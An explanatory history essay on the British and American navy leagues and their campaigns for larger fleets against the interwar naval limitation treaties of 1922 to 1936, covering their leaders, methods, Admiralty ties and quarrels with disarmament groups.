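# Navy leagues and the big-navy campaign against interwar disarmament

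## What were the navy leagues, and what was being limited?

A navy league is a civilian membership society that campaigns for a stronger national navy. Britons formed one in the winter of 1894–95, Germans in 1898 and Americans in 1902, while the industrial powers were competing to build battleships. After the First World War, the main naval powers limited their fleets by treaty between 1922 and 1936. The navy leagues, along with veterans' associations, patriotic societies (voluntary groups that promote national loyalty and defence), some shipbuilders and many admirals, fought the limits or pressed their governments to build every ship the treaties allowed. They formed the big-navy side of the argument, opposed by a limitation side that pressed for treaty limits.

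### The leagues before 1914

The British league grew out of a newspaper scare in 1894, when Spenser Wilkinson, the military correspondent of the *Pall Mall Gazette*, wrote a series of articles on British sea power. A group of sympathisers began to organise that December, and the league held its first general meeting in January 1895, chaired by the paper's editor, the Unionist MP Henry Cust. Thompson (2026), in *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain*, dates the league from December 1894, while a league badge in the National Maritime Museum reads "Founded January 1895", so both years appear in histories. The league's purpose, set at the January meeting, was to make "the Command of the Sea" the first object of national policy and to spread information about how far the empire's trade and existence depended on it.

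Navalism, the belief behind this programme, went beyond wanting an adequate fleet for defence. Navalists held that national power and prestige rest on a large navy, so a smaller one would diminish a country even if nobody threatened it. Any agreement to limit the number of ships was bound to trouble them.

The league's methods changed little over the next forty years. It set up local branches, published a journal, sent lecturers round the country, wrote to newspapers, and from its early years made the anniversary of Trafalgar a public occasion. Thompson's chapter on the league's organisation describes how it sent candidates "test questions" at the 1895 general election to get them to promise support for adequate naval spending. It did so again at later elections.

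Members disagreed from the start about how hard to push. Fleming, a historian of British navalism, identifies two camps. A minority, strongest among the leaders, wanted the league to act as an unofficial overseer of naval policy and to attack ministers and admirals where necessary. The more cautious majority preferred to educate the public and stay on good terms with the Admiralty, the government department that ran the navy. In 1908 some of the minority broke away to found the Imperial Maritime League, which remained much smaller than the older league but pushed it to criticise officials more freely.

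Thompson writes that by the outbreak of war in 1914 the Navy League "boasted" nearly 125,000 members in more than 150 branches, but local support could be weaker than that total suggests. Fleming (2023), in *Empire, Community, and the Limits of 'Sea-Mindedness'*, found that the Worcester branch, one of the earliest, had support from leading local politicians, working-class and lower-middle-class members, access to schoolchildren and hardly any opposition. Its membership still stagnated as rival patriotic leagues appeared. Most people in the town seem to have accepted the league's message without feeling any need to pay a subscription.

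According to its own account, *New York Council*, the Navy League of the United States began on 20 November 1902, when prominent New Yorkers met at the New York Yacht Club to form a society that would protect the country against invasion. President Theodore Roosevelt, a keen naval enthusiast, encouraged them. Several founders had served in the navy in both the Civil War and the 1898 war with Spain. The founders argued that an enemy could reach the United States only by sea, so an adequate fleet was the cheapest way to secure peace.

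### What the treaties limited

The First World War removed the German fleet and left the United States and Japan with much larger ones. Britain had given up its "two-power standard", a navy equal to the next two combined, in 1909, when the Admiralty concluded that the country could not afford to build against Germany and the United States together. It now faced a building race with the United States, which was richer. In November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington with a plan to limit the fleets. According to 1914-1918-online, a scholarly encyclopedia of the war, he proposed building no new capital ships for ten years, scrapping those under construction, and fixing the ratio between the American, British and Japanese fleets at 10:10:6. The conference adopted most of the plan. Four further steps followed over the next fourteen years.

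| Date | Event | What it limited |
|---|---|---|
| February 1922 | Washington Treaty: United States, British Empire, Japan, France, Italy | Total tonnage of capital ships, at 5:5:3 for Britain, the United States and Japan; total tonnage of aircraft carriers |
| Summer 1927 | Geneva conference: United States, Britain, Japan | Nothing; the delegates could not agree on cruisers |
| April 1930 | London Treaty: the five Washington powers, with fleet totals for three | Cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the United States, Britain and Japan |
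| December 1934 | Japan's notice that it would leave the Washington Treaty | Ended that treaty for every party on 31 December 1936 |
| March 1936 | Second London Treaty: United States, Britain, France | Size and guns of individual ships, with no fleet totals |

Capital ships were battleships and battlecruisers, the largest gun-carrying warships. Tonnage is a ship's displacement, which the negotiators measured with the ship manned, armed and provisioned but without fuel. The Washington treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000 tons, and no single ship could exceed 35,000 tons. If every ship were the maximum size, the United States and the British Empire could each have fifteen and Japan nine. The Americans and British therefore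 had parity with each other and a 5:3 ratio over Japan, whose officers described their share as 60 per cent.

Those were ceilings for future fleets. In 1922 the powers kept older ships of mixed sizes. Britain kept 22 ships totalling 580,450 tons, the United States 18 totalling 500,650 and Japan 10 totalling 301,320. The treaty let Britain build two new ships and the United States finish two, and required both to scrap older ones in exchange, so that the fleets would move closer to the ratio over time. The three powers also promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases on most of their Pacific islands, which mattered to American and Japanese planners at least as much as the tonnage did.

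Parity sounded generous to both English-speaking powers, but it gave the United States a right to equality without having to win a building race and ended a supremacy that Britain had held for over a century. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation, 1927-1936*, argues that the system allowed Britain to hand naval supremacy to the United States under the name of parity, with little friction and with hardly anyone recognising it. A British navalist could object to the word "parity" because it obscured this transfer.

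The Washington Treaty limited each cruiser, a fast, medium-sized warship that protected or raided trade, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. It did not limit how many cruisers a navy could have, so navies began to compete in building them. President Coolidge called the Geneva conference of 1927 to close this gap. In Hall's judgement, the conference's failure brought Anglo-American relations to their lowest point.

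The London Treaty of 1930 set separate tonnage limits for heavy cruisers, light cruisers, destroyers and submarines for six years. According to the text reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, the United States could have 180,000 tons of heavy cruisers (those with guns above 6.1 inches), Britain 146,800 and Japan 108,400, or 60 per cent of the American figure. Japan was allowed about 70 per cent of the American tonnage in light cruisers and destroyers, and all three countries could have 52,700 tons of submarines. Japan's total across these classes was 69.75 per cent of the American total, and there was a furious dispute in Tokyo over whether that figure or the 60 per cent in heavy cruisers mattered more. The treaty also postponed all replacement of American, British and Japanese capital ships until after 1936. France and Italy accepted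 some of its general rules but not the limits on fleet totals.

The 1936 treaty, reproduced by NavWeaps as *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, set no limit on a navy's total tonnage, so a government that observed it could build as many battleships as it could pay for. It kept the 35,000-ton maximum for a capital ship and lowered the maximum gun caliber to 14 inches, but the limit would return to 16 inches if any Washington signatory refused to conform by April 1937. Each party had to notify the others of a new warship at least four months before laying the keel. Japan did not sign. Hall dates the end of naval limitation to 1936.

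### Who had to approve a treaty

A signed treaty became binding only when it was ratified, and the Washington text left ratification to each power's "constitutional methods". Because these methods differed, the campaigns in each country had different people to persuade. A veto point is political scientists' term for a place in a political system where one body can stop a decision.

In the United States, the Senate was the clearest place to block a treaty. The president could ratify a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present consented. With 96 seats in the Senate, 33 opponents could defeat a treaty that the president, the House of Representatives and most of the public supported. The Senate consented to the Washington Treaty on 29 March 1922, seven weeks after the signing, and to the London Treaty on 21 July 1930, on the understanding that no secret agreements lay behind it. Building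 warships, by contrast, required simple majorities in both houses of Congress every time, to authorise the ships and to fund them.

British governments had a freer hand, because the cabinet decided on treaties and the Crown ratified them without a vote in Parliament. Parliament still mattered, because only an Act could stop private shipyards from building warships that a treaty forbade, and the House of Commons voted the navy's budget each year. There was also a recent precedent for opposition in Parliament. Hall recounts how, in 1911, the House of Lords rejected a declaration on the rights of neutral shipping in wartime, which a conference in London had produced in 1908–9. But the Parliament Act of the same year left the Lords able only to delay most bills, so a campaign against a later naval treaty had to win over the cabinet or frighten the governing party's MPs.

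Japan's approval process had the most steps. Under the constitution of 1889, the emperor concluded treaties on the advice of his ministers. The cabinet had to agree on the terms, and the Privy Council, a body of appointed senior statesmen, examined the treaty before the emperor ratified it. The elected parliament, the Diet, voted on the budget but not on ratification. The difficulty lay with the naval general staff, which planned operations and reported directly to the emperor. The cabinet customarily obtained its consent on fleet strength, but it was unsettled whether the cabinet could proceed without it. In 1930, opponents of the London Treaty claimed that the cabinet had infringed the emperor's right of supreme command over the armed forces.

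Any one of the five parties could end the Washington Treaty for all of them by giving two years' written notice, without the others' agreement. For the treaty to end at the earliest permitted date, a government had to give notice by the end of December 1934. A movement that had failed to stop ratification could therefore wait for that month and press one government to give notice.

### The limitation side

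Supporters of the treaties had varied motives, and many were not pacifists. Hughes wanted to end an expensive naval race on terms that suited the United States. In Japan, as the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains, moderates accepted cuts because a race would burden the economy, and Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the delegation, saw that a treaty would shrink the American fleet as well as his own. Outside government, the largest British body was the League of Nations Union (LNU), which supported the League of Nations and disarmament by international agreement but accepted the use of force to uphold international law. The historian Martin Ceadel distinguishes pacifism, the belief that all war is always wrong, from "pacificism", the belief that war is sometimes necessary but that preventing it should come before other political aims. The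 LNU held the second belief. Convinced pacifists and the socialist left worked alongside it and often went further.

Sociologists use the term countermovement for a movement that organises in response to another and seeks to block or reverse its gains. The navy leagues fit this definition only loosely. The British league was a quarter of a century old when the Washington conference met, and it had developed as a campaign for more ships when there was no strong disarmament movement to resist. After 1921 it could use its branches, lectures and letters to the press against limitation, and to that extent it acted as a countermovement. Disarmament campaigners also responded to the leagues. Philip Noel-Baker, a Labour politician and a leading figure in the LNU, devoted part of his 1936 book on the arms trade to attacking the propaganda of the British Navy League and its counterpart for air power,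 the Air League.

### Three different aims

People on the big-navy side wanted different things, though contemporaries and historians have often treated them as one group. Some opposed any treaty because they believed each nation alone should decide the size of its navy, and a better ratio would not have changed their minds. They won only if ratification failed or a government withdrew.

Others accepted limitation in principle but objected to a particular ratio or to another term, such as the ban on Pacific bases or the limit on cruiser gun size. A more favourable number could satisfy them, at least for a time. Much of the Japanese naval staff's case in 1930 was of this kind, since it concerned whether Japan could safely accept less than 70 per cent of American strength in heavy cruisers.

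A person could fully support a naval treaty and still demand that the government build all the ships it allowed, because no power was required to build up to the limits. The London Treaty permitted the United States eighteen heavy cruisers and recorded that the country "contemplates" completing fifteen by 1935, but it did not oblige Congress to pay for any. An American who wanted those cruisers could argue that parity on paper was worthless without ships. Someone making that argument might support limitation and think that a weak navy would tempt other powers to cheat, or might oppose limitation and, having lost the vote on the treaty, want as many ships as it allowed.

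A vote to fund cruisers is therefore not evidence that the campaign against a treaty succeeded, and ratification of a treaty was not a defeat for those who only wanted ships built up to its limits. The British Navy League also changed its aim between 1919 and 1922, going from demanding naval supremacy to accepting arms limitation, and then back again.

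## Why did Britain's Navy League back the Washington Treaty and then turn against limitation?

Soon after the armistice of November 1918, the Navy League repeated its prewar call for Britain to keep its naval supremacy. Rowan Thompson's *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain*, which draws on the league's minute books and annual reports, shows that its leaders admitted in the report for 1919 that they had had difficulty framing a policy. They cited the disappearance of the German fleet, the long peace conference, the birth of the League of Nations, the attitude of the United States and the lack of any declared British naval policy. They decided that the league should take no part in anything "controversial or political".

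Before 1914 the Navy League could argue for a larger fleet by pointing to the battleships Germany was building. In 1919 that rival was gone, and the only navy likely to overtake Britain's belonged to the United States, which had just fought on the same side.

### Support for an agreement, 1919–1922

The Navy League's chairman, V. Biscoe Tritton, and its general secretary, Rear-Admiral Ronald Hopwood, led the league to favour limiting navies by international agreement and to accept collective security, the idea that states should keep the peace by acting together against an aggressor. The league insisted that its main object was still adequate naval protection for British subjects and commerce. But it now argued that no maritime power threatened civilisation, and that only an international agreement could prevent competitive building. It praised the "noble aims" of the Washington Treaty, under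 which Britain accepted equality with the United States in capital ships.

The league had a reasonable case for backing the treaty. If Britain could not afford a building race, a treaty that prevented one might protect its trade better than a campaign for ships that the Treasury would not fund. However, the league had recruited members since 1895 by promising to fight for command of the sea, and parity with the United States was less than that. Members who had joined to defend British supremacy had good reason to feel that the league's leaders had changed its purpose.

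Five senior members resigned from the league's Executive Committee, and many branches objected too. Patrick Hannon, a Conservative MP and leading member, left later in 1921. In a letter that October he called the league "a bedraggled and demoralised kitchen-maid of the League of Nations Union", which navalists regarded as their chief opponent. Arnold White, a naval journalist who had given much of his life to the league, complained to its president in January 1922 that it was now apparently a branch of the League of Nations.

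Thompson's source for the five resignations is *The Times* of 4 March 1921, eight months before the Washington conference opened, and Hannon wrote his letter two weeks before the opening. The rebels could not yet have known the treaty's ratios, so they were objecting to the principle of limitation by agreement. Redford (2011), in *Collective security and internal dissent*, concludes that by the winter of 1921–22 the leaders were preoccupied with the revolt rather than with the treaty's impact. When the British government gave up its claim to naval supremacy, the Navy League, the country's main navalist organisation, supported the decision while fighting its own members.

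In 1922 the Duke of Sutherland replaced the Duke of Somerset as president, and Sir Cyril Cobb became chairman and served until 1934. The league returned to something close to its pre-war programme, which moved it towards the members who had left, as it had done after the split of 1908. Sutherland was an odd choice to restore the old policy, since he was also president of the Air League and a junior minister at the Air Ministry. In 1924 he told the Navy League's Grand Council that he could not do justice to both services. Lord Linlithgow, who had just served as civil lord, a junior minister at the Admiralty, succeeded him.

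A change of leaders could reverse the policy because so few people had made it. Ordinary members' views are harder to establish. Membership and the number of branches fell during the quarrel, but some members may have let their subscriptions lapse because the war was over. Members who were content with the treaty also had less reason than Hannon or White to write angry letters, so they probably left less evidence of their views.

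### Singapore and Geneva

In 1924 Ramsay MacDonald's Labour government suspended work on a naval base at Singapore, which gave the league a cause to unite around. It sent a statement to every branch and to the newspapers, warning that a disarmed empire would tempt foreign rivals. Cobb accused Labour of lacking "a proper sense of Empire". Lord Curzon, Leo Amery and Winston Churchill spoke at the league's protest meeting, and Stanley Baldwin, the Conservative leader, wrote that he was delighted to see the league take up the question.

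The league could support the Singapore base without repudiating the Washington Treaty, because the treaty's ban on new Pacific bases did not cover Singapore. Party politics probably also helped. A coalition that included Conservatives had agreed to the Washington terms, but Labour alone had stopped work on the base, so the league's Conservative supporters could attack that decision without criticising their own leaders.

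The league turned more clearly against further limitation in 1927, the year of the Geneva conference on cruisers and other smaller warships. At its Grand Council that year, the league welcomed agreements that would reduce friction between nations, but claimed for Britain an "inalienable right" to decide how large a navy the empire needed. Taken literally, this left little room for a treaty, because Britain could accept only a limit at or above the strength it had chosen. Linlithgow told the meeting that people who wanted Britain to take off its armour while others stayed armed were either "imbecile" or in the pay of England's enemies.

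When the British delegates refused to compromise on cruisers, the league supported them and argued publicly with Gilbert Murray, the classical scholar who chaired the LNU. The league was now backing a Conservative government, and the Conservative Party conference took the same side.

The league had a similar response to the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which governments renounced war as an instrument of national policy. Its executive resolved privately that the pact should bring "no slackening nor alteration" in league policy. Publicly, it worried that the pact would encourage demands for naval cuts, and recalled that treaties had become "Scraps of Paper" once a nation decided on war.

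### The meeting of February 1930

Just before the London Naval Conference in January 1930, the league held a public meeting where speakers wished the delegates success. Lord Bridgeman, the minister in charge of the navy until 1929, welcomed an end to competitive building so long as the navy could still protect Britain, the empire and the trade routes. During the conference the league sent leaflets to MPs, arranged lectures and branch meetings, and issued statements through newspapers and its journal, *The Navy*.

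Its best-publicised event was a meeting in London on 26 February, while the negotiations were in progress. The meeting unanimously passed a resolution against any further reduction of the navy. Churchill, a former chancellor of the exchequer and the main speaker, argued that British naval needs should be fixed by "ourselves and ourselves alone". The league had taken the same position in 1927.

Four days before the meeting, Churchill wrote privately to Lord Balfour, a former prime minister, that the Foreign Office had informally told him a speech threatening the government if it gave way any more "would be extremely welcome". He promised to give ministers "the support of a good hearty kick". If his account is right, part of the government had invited a protest against itself, presumably so that the British delegates could cite opposition at home when the other powers asked for concessions.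 Churchill's letter is the only evidence of the message, so it is unclear who sent it and whether any minister approved.

The meeting did not prevent an agreement. In March the LNU's executive privately recorded its anxiety about the slow progress of the talks. But in June, two months after the London Treaty was signed, Murray assured the LNU's General Council that "the militarist party" was beaten and now fought, spoke and felt like a minority.

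### Lord Lloyd's presidency

George Lloyd, a peer and former governor of Bombay and high commissioner in Egypt, was president of the league from 1930 to 1941. He belonged to the diehard right of the Conservative Party and was among its earliest advocates of rearmament. Earlier presidents had taken little part in daily business, but Lloyd rarely missed a meeting of the executive. Linlithgow, despite his remarks of 1927, had warned in his final address that any jingoism or reputation for being "cranky" would make the league useless.

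Under Lloyd the league opposed the World Disarmament Conference, which began at Geneva in February 1932. It asked the government to build the navy up to the maximum allowed by the London Treaty, although it had resisted the treaty's negotiation. In its New Year message of January 1933, the league declared that Britain could no longer be "fettered and bound by treaties". A navalist could hold both positions by treating the treaty's limit as the minimum Britain needed. But a reader who saw only the demand for full treaty tonnage might have mistaken the league for a supporter of the treaty.

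When news of German naval and submarine building alarmed some Navy League members in 1935, Lloyd tempered their demands for faster British construction. He nevertheless attacked that year's Anglo-German Naval Agreement, which allowed Germany a fleet 35 per cent the size of Britain's. He told the House of Lords that it breached the Treaty of Versailles and that the government had not consulted France or Italy. He said that "naval security was far more important than naval limitation".

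The league stepped up its lectures, pamphlets and public meetings for the second London conference, which opened in December 1935. Lady Houston, a rich newspaper owner who detested MacDonald, gave it £10,000, and Lloyd considered taking money from arms firms, a practice the league had publicly opposed until then. He told the executive that the campaign must not embarrass the British representatives. Early in 1936 Rear-Admiral Henry Thursfield, a league member and naval correspondent of *The Times*, assured the executive that the Admiralty was alert to the danger of further limits. Lloyd advised holding back until the government published its defence plans. The Defence White Paper of March 1936 stressed the importance of the navy, which satisfied the league on its main demand, and it gave more attention to the merchant fleet.

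### How the league campaigned

The league still pressed parliamentary candidates at general elections, as it had with its test questions since 1895. It supplied MPs with information for debates, and sympathetic members of both houses raised naval questions. League members also joined private deputations to Andrew Bonar Law and Baldwin, when each was prime minister, on the state of the shipping industry and other subjects.

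The Navy League did most of its work outside Westminster. It had branches in ports such as Bristol and Plymouth, in inland cities such as Birmingham, Sheffield and Manchester, and overseas. Its lecturers spoke in schools, libraries and Rotary clubs, and women often lectured far more than men did. In the 1930s the league told working-class audiences that a larger navy would reopen derelict shipyards and employ skilled men on unemployment relief.

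Some organisations eventually stopped inviting these speakers. The National Federation of Women's Institutes, which represented local women's societies, resolved in 1934 to invite no more Navy League lecturers because some had attacked the League of Nations and pacifism at its meetings. Lloyd met the federation's president, Lady Denman, and then its executive, but failed to change their minds and accused the federation of being a pacifist body. Denman replied that members were free to organise meetings for militarism or pacifism in other capacities, but that the federation avoided party politics and sectarian disputes. Yet the Somerset federation, after hearing one league speaker, observed that pacifism could also mean a foolish idealism that favoured one-sided disarmament.

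Each year the league marked Trafalgar Day, the anniversary of Nelson's victory on 21 October 1805, with ceremonies, banquets and messages about sea power. Women from the league usually laid the wreath at Nelson's tomb in St Paul's Cathedral. The league also ran the Sea Cadet Corps, which trained boys in seamanship, discipline and duty. At their annual camps, cadets staged mock raids with rifles, bayonets and blank ammunition. Publicly the league emphasised citizenship and character, but it also valued the corps as a reserve of disciplined manpower.

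These activities may help to explain why the league survived its crisis. A member who disliked Tritton's policy could still help to run a cadet unit or a Trafalgar Day ceremony, or support the charities that the league managed. One of these, a fund for the families of dead sailors set up after the Battle of Jutland in 1916, had raised more than half a million pounds by 1928.

### The Admiralty

The league could campaign for a larger naval budget more easily than serving officers could. Earl Beatty, the professional head of the navy from 1919 to 1927, thought it "wholly desirable" that such an organisation should exist. Ernle Chatfield, another member of the Admiralty's board, said that if there were no Navy League "we should have to create one". The historian Christopher Bell, whom Thompson quotes, attributes their attitude to the league's ability to appeal directly to the public, which the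 navy felt unable to do.

By the early 1930s every admiral of the fleet, active or retired, had agreed to be an honorary vice-president of the Navy League. Philip Noel-Baker of the League of Nations Union asked whether the Admiralty and the public were bound to listen to a body with such support. Lloyd also saw the drawback of such close ties to the navy, and in 1933 he wanted the next chairman to be a civilian politician rather than a distinguished naval officer.

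The clearest evidence that the Admiralty tried to direct the campaign comes from the executive's minutes for 6 November 1930. Commander Denny, the general secretary, reported that the Admiralty wanted the league to emphasise "very much" that the government should provide the full tonnage allotted under the London Treaty, then seven months old. The Admiralty could not defy the government that had signed the treaty, but it could ask a private society to demand every ship the treaty permitted. The minutes record Denny's account, not a written instruction from the Admiralty. The league made that demand in 1932, although it might well have done so without prompting.

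The league's relationship with the Admiralty also restrained it. The league needed the Admiralty's help with the Sea Cadets and naval displays, and by the late 1930s it had become much less hostile to the government. *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain* attributes this partly to the closer relationship. Rearmament was also giving the league much of what it had asked for, so it had less to complain about.

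### Conservatives and the far right

The league claimed to be nonpartisan. Before 1914 many Liberals had supported it, but between the wars few Liberals or Labour politicians took part. Sutherland also presided over the Primrose League, which existed to promote Conservative values, and the politicians at the Singapore meeting were mainly from the right.

Several leading members had links to the far right. Viscount Lymington, chairman from 1934 to 1936, belonged to the English Mistery, an anti-democratic royalist group, and had met Hitler in 1931. Lord Sydenham, deputy president from 1926 to 1932, wrote for a pro-German newspaper and belonged to several far-right groups. League officials considered asking the British Fascists to help raise money on Trafalgar Day. In the 1930s, some right-wing Conservatives talked of Lloyd as a possible temporary dictator in place of Baldwin, and Lady Houston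 offered £100,000 to support a bid for the leadership, but nothing came of it.

In 1935 *The Jewish Chronicle* accused two speakers, Admiral Wilmot Nicholson and Captain Bernard Acworth, of using a league platform in Kensington for anti-Semitic propaganda. The league distanced itself from the reported remarks, and Acworth later won a libel action against the paper. Whatever the speakers had said, the episode damaged the league's claim to be non-political, because members of the British Union of Fascists had attended in uniform.

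Thompson cautions that attending or even joining a right-wing club did not make someone a convinced fascist, particularly in the 1920s, when British fascism was closer to conventional Conservatism. Admiration for Germany did not usually weaken a member's support for rearmament. Most of the people he names wanted a stronger navy because they feared for Britain's position in the world. The links are therefore better evidence of the circles from which the league drew its leaders than of its naval policy, which followed Admiralty opinion more closely than that of any fascist group.

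### The quarrel with the League of Nations Union

The Navy League's dispute with the LNU centred on unilateral disarmament. The LNU supported cutting armaments by agreement, but Navy League speakers repeatedly accused it of wanting Britain to disarm alone, whatever other countries did.

In December 1927 the Navy League and the Air League tried to get the LNU to join them in opposing one-sided disarmament. P. R. C. Groves, the Air League's secretary general, wrote to Lord Robert Cecil, the LNU's president, about a joint memorandum. Cecil declined two days later, explaining that the two leagues wanted to keep the navy and air force at full strength "for the present", while the LNU sought peace through international cooperation. He did not think these aims necessarily contradicted each other, but he called the leagues "essentially national in their outlook" and the LNU mainly international.

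The leagues published their memorandum in *The Times* on 24 February 1928 anyway. They claimed that "extremists" within the LNU favoured one-sided disarmament, and warned that the empire would be in danger if these extremists came to control the LNU. In July Groves demanded that the LNU's General Council publicly repudiate unilateral disarmament. John Hills, the acting chairman, replied that the LNU did not support it and had already made this clear.

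In 1931 the Navy League again accused the League of Nations Union (LNU) of supporting unilateral disarmament. The LNU's journal, *Headway*, responded with a notice that by "disarmament" it always meant reduction and limitation by international agreement. In 1936 the secretary of the Navy League's Kensington branch was still asking Cecil what protest the LNU had made against unilateral disarmament. The charge misrepresented LNU policy, though some individual members may have held the view. It also helped the Navy League, because it was much easier to argue against Britain disarming alone than against a treaty that also bound Britain's rivals.

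Cecil and Lloyd debated the dispute on BBC radio, and Murray wrote to *The Times* about the Navy League's "purely nationalist outlook". In 1934–35 the LNU organised the Peace Ballot, a national vote on disarmament and collective security. The Navy League called the ballot misguided and its questions misleading, but did little to oppose it publicly.

### The Air League's hesitation

The Air League, founded in 1909, went through a similar change about eight years after the Navy League. In 1929 its chairman, Gerald Merton, proposed that it put less emphasis on military air power and more on civil flying, to attract members with a "more pacific frame of mind". J. T. C. Moore-Brabazon, a pioneer aviator on its executive, agreed that telling people they would be murdered in their beds no longer frightened them. In June 1930 the executive resolved to support the ideal of general disarmament and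 to leave technical schemes to others.

Two members of the executive, Harold Balfour and Francis Yeats-Brown, resigned in 1931, complaining that the policy was too pacific. At the end of that year the executive decided to do nothing more about the coming disarmament conference because the subject was too complicated, an odd reason given that the society's members included aircraft designers and former Air Ministry officials. By late 1932 the society was publicly opposing air disarmament, and it became more forceful after J. A. Chamier became secretary general in 1933, the year Germany left the conference.

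In both the Navy League and the Air League, a small group of leaders moved towards disarmament when Britain faced no obvious enemy, some militant members resigned, and new leaders restored the old policy. The Air League's executive later heard that it had been "marking time" because British aviation had faced no threat. This suggests that the Navy League's change in 1919 was more than a whim of Tritton and Hopwood. Still, neither league abandoned its original cause for long. The Navy League took its cause up again in 1922, well before Germany became a danger again.

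### Did organised militarism survive the First World War?

Historians long held that war-weary Britons had no use for the Edwardian patriotic leagues, and that organised militarism dissolved after 1918. Matthew Hendley argued more narrowly that some patriotic and imperial societies survived the war by focusing on education and social work, while militaristic ones did not. Redford treats the Navy League's crisis as evidence of "the collapse of British navalism".

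Thompson replies that Hendley's evidence for militaristic societies comes from only one, the National Service League, which had campaigned for conscription and temporarily obtained it during the war. The Navy League survived, with a journal, branches, a youth movement and prominent speakers, so Thompson is more convincing than Hendley on that point. But he chose two leagues that lasted, so his evidence cannot show how many others failed.

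Thompson makes a larger claim in *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain*, that militaristic sentiment remained an important part of mainstream political culture, but the support for this is weaker. Hundreds of thousands of people watched military displays each year, but they could enjoy them without wanting more cruisers. Thompson also treats the hostility of the league's opponents as a partial measure of its influence, yet campaigners such as Noel-Baker had reasons to exaggerate the strength of the people they blamed for defeating disarmament. He accepts that the league may have had no decisive effect on military policy. In the doctoral thesis behind the book, *The peculiarities of British militarism* (Thompson, 2019), he writes more cautiously that the leagues' place in public life was similar to their Edwardian one, "if more contested and complex".

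Redford's word "collapse" fits the years he studied, 1919 to 1922, when the league supported the treaty that ended British supremacy, but not the later campaigns over Singapore, Geneva and London. The league's practical demands did change permanently, however. As late as October 1935 it was warning that it might soon be too late to "recover our supremacy", but for much of the decade it had asked only for the full London Treaty tonnage, which would still have left the United States with a navy equal to Britain's.

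## How did the Navy League of the United States campaign, and how did its 1931 clash with Hoover end?

The Navy League of the United States was weak when the Washington conference met in November 1921. It had campaigned loudly for a bigger fleet in 1915 and 1916, but in 1917 it quarrelled with Josephus Daniels, the secretary of the navy, who barred its representatives from ships and naval stations. The end of the war removed the German threat, as it did for the British league. The Online Books Page, a catalogue of digitised books, lists eight of the league's publications from 1915 to 1918 and none from then until 1931. Libraries do not keep every pamphlet, so the gap is only a rough sign that the league was doing little.

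The main American resistance to the Washington plan therefore came from inside the Navy Department. The General Board, a panel of senior officers, advised the secretary of the navy but had no executive powers. Secretary John D. Long created it in 1900 as a substitute for a naval general staff, which he feared would become more powerful than the secretary (Price 1989, *A Study of the General Board of the U.S. Navy, 1929-1933*). In 1921 the Board proposed that the United States and Britain each build up to a million tons of capital ships and Japan to 600,000 (Braisted 1991, lecture, *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*). Secretary of State Hughes adopted limits of about half those figures, and the Board's protests achieved nothing.

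Like the Admiralty, the Board could not easily campaign in public, and during the 1920s the league gradually took on that role.

### Navy Day

The league began its recovery by promoting a holiday. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Navy Day* (2015), in 1922 it sought a national day to celebrate the navy and chose 27 October, the birthday of the late Theodore Roosevelt. theleansubmariner's *October 27, 1922 was the very first Navy Day* (2018), a blog post that draws on newspapers of the time, credits the choice to the league and the Navy Department together. Washington held ceremonies at Arlington and at the statue of John Paul Jones, a naval hero of the American Revolution, and the War Department closed so that its staff could attend. The Atlantic Fleet anchored at New York. Newspapers also reported celebrations in London, Paris and Rome.

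Navy Day became an annual event that small-town newspapers covered. In a year when October 27 fell on a Sunday, the notice *Navy Day Will Be Observed Oct 28* in a Utah paper said that the country would celebrate on Monday and that the league had begun the custom.

Navy Day was much like the British league's Trafalgar Day, but the Navy Department was more closely involved. Serving officers gave speeches around the country, and the American league wrote sample texts for them. This small private society therefore had uniformed speakers at almost no cost, but the president, as the officers' commander-in-chief, could order them to stop using its texts.

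### William Howard Gardiner

Gardiner, the league's president from 1928 to 1933, had never served in the navy. A November 1931 profile in Time described him as a Boston-born chemist who had gone into electrical engineering and made enough money to retire to a comfortable house in Manhattan. His friends called him "the Admiral", which pleased him. He travelled constantly between New York and the league's headquarters in Washington, half a mile from the White House.

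The league he ran was small. Its members, who were civilians and retired naval officers, contributed $30,000 a year. Lady Houston gave the British league more than that in a single gift in 1935, and one heavy cruiser cost the American government over 500 times the league's annual contributions. The league spent its money on publicity, chiefly press statements, pamphlets and tables comparing the world's fleets. It also addressed politicians directly, as in its 1931 open letter to Burton French, an Idaho congressman who dealt with naval spending bills in the House of Representatives.

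Because its campaign relied heavily on figures, the league depended on a reputation for expertise. It advertised that it had specialised in accurate naval information for over a quarter of a century. Gardiner wrote on strategy, and the Naval War College's archives hold his 1927 paper, *The Training of Sea Power to the United States*. He associated with admirals, and *Time* reported that he was reputedly so well informed that the General Board would have welcomed him as a colleague.

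Gardiner and the Board wanted similar things. Gardiner's slogan was "a Navy second to none", and Rear-Admiral Hilary Jones, the Board's authority on arms limitation, wanted a navy at least equal to any other and able to protect American citizens and interests around the world. Jones and his colleagues also believed that equal fleets would still leave Britain stronger at sea, because it had bases worldwide and five times as many large merchant ships that could be converted into cruisers.

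It is less clear whether the Board directed the league. President Herbert Hoover suspected that many officers were secretly encouraging Gardiner to stir up opposition to White House policy. Time's account is evidence of close acquaintance and shared opinions, but it contains nothing as definite as the British league's November 1930 minute on the Admiralty's wishes.

### The London Treaty

American navalists objected to the London Treaty of 1930 mainly because of its terms on cruisers. The General Board preferred large cruisers with 8-inch guns because the United States had few overseas bases and needed ships with a long range. By February 1929, after Congress had voted for fifteen more cruisers, the United States had 33 built, building or authorised, 23 of them with 8-inch guns, five more than the treaty would allow. Under the treaty, the United States had to use the rest of its cruiser tonnage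 for ships with guns of about 6 inches, the type Britain preferred.

Gardiner called this a "surrender to the British". He had been criticising Hoover since before the conference and accused him of "congenital pacifism" and of starving the navy.

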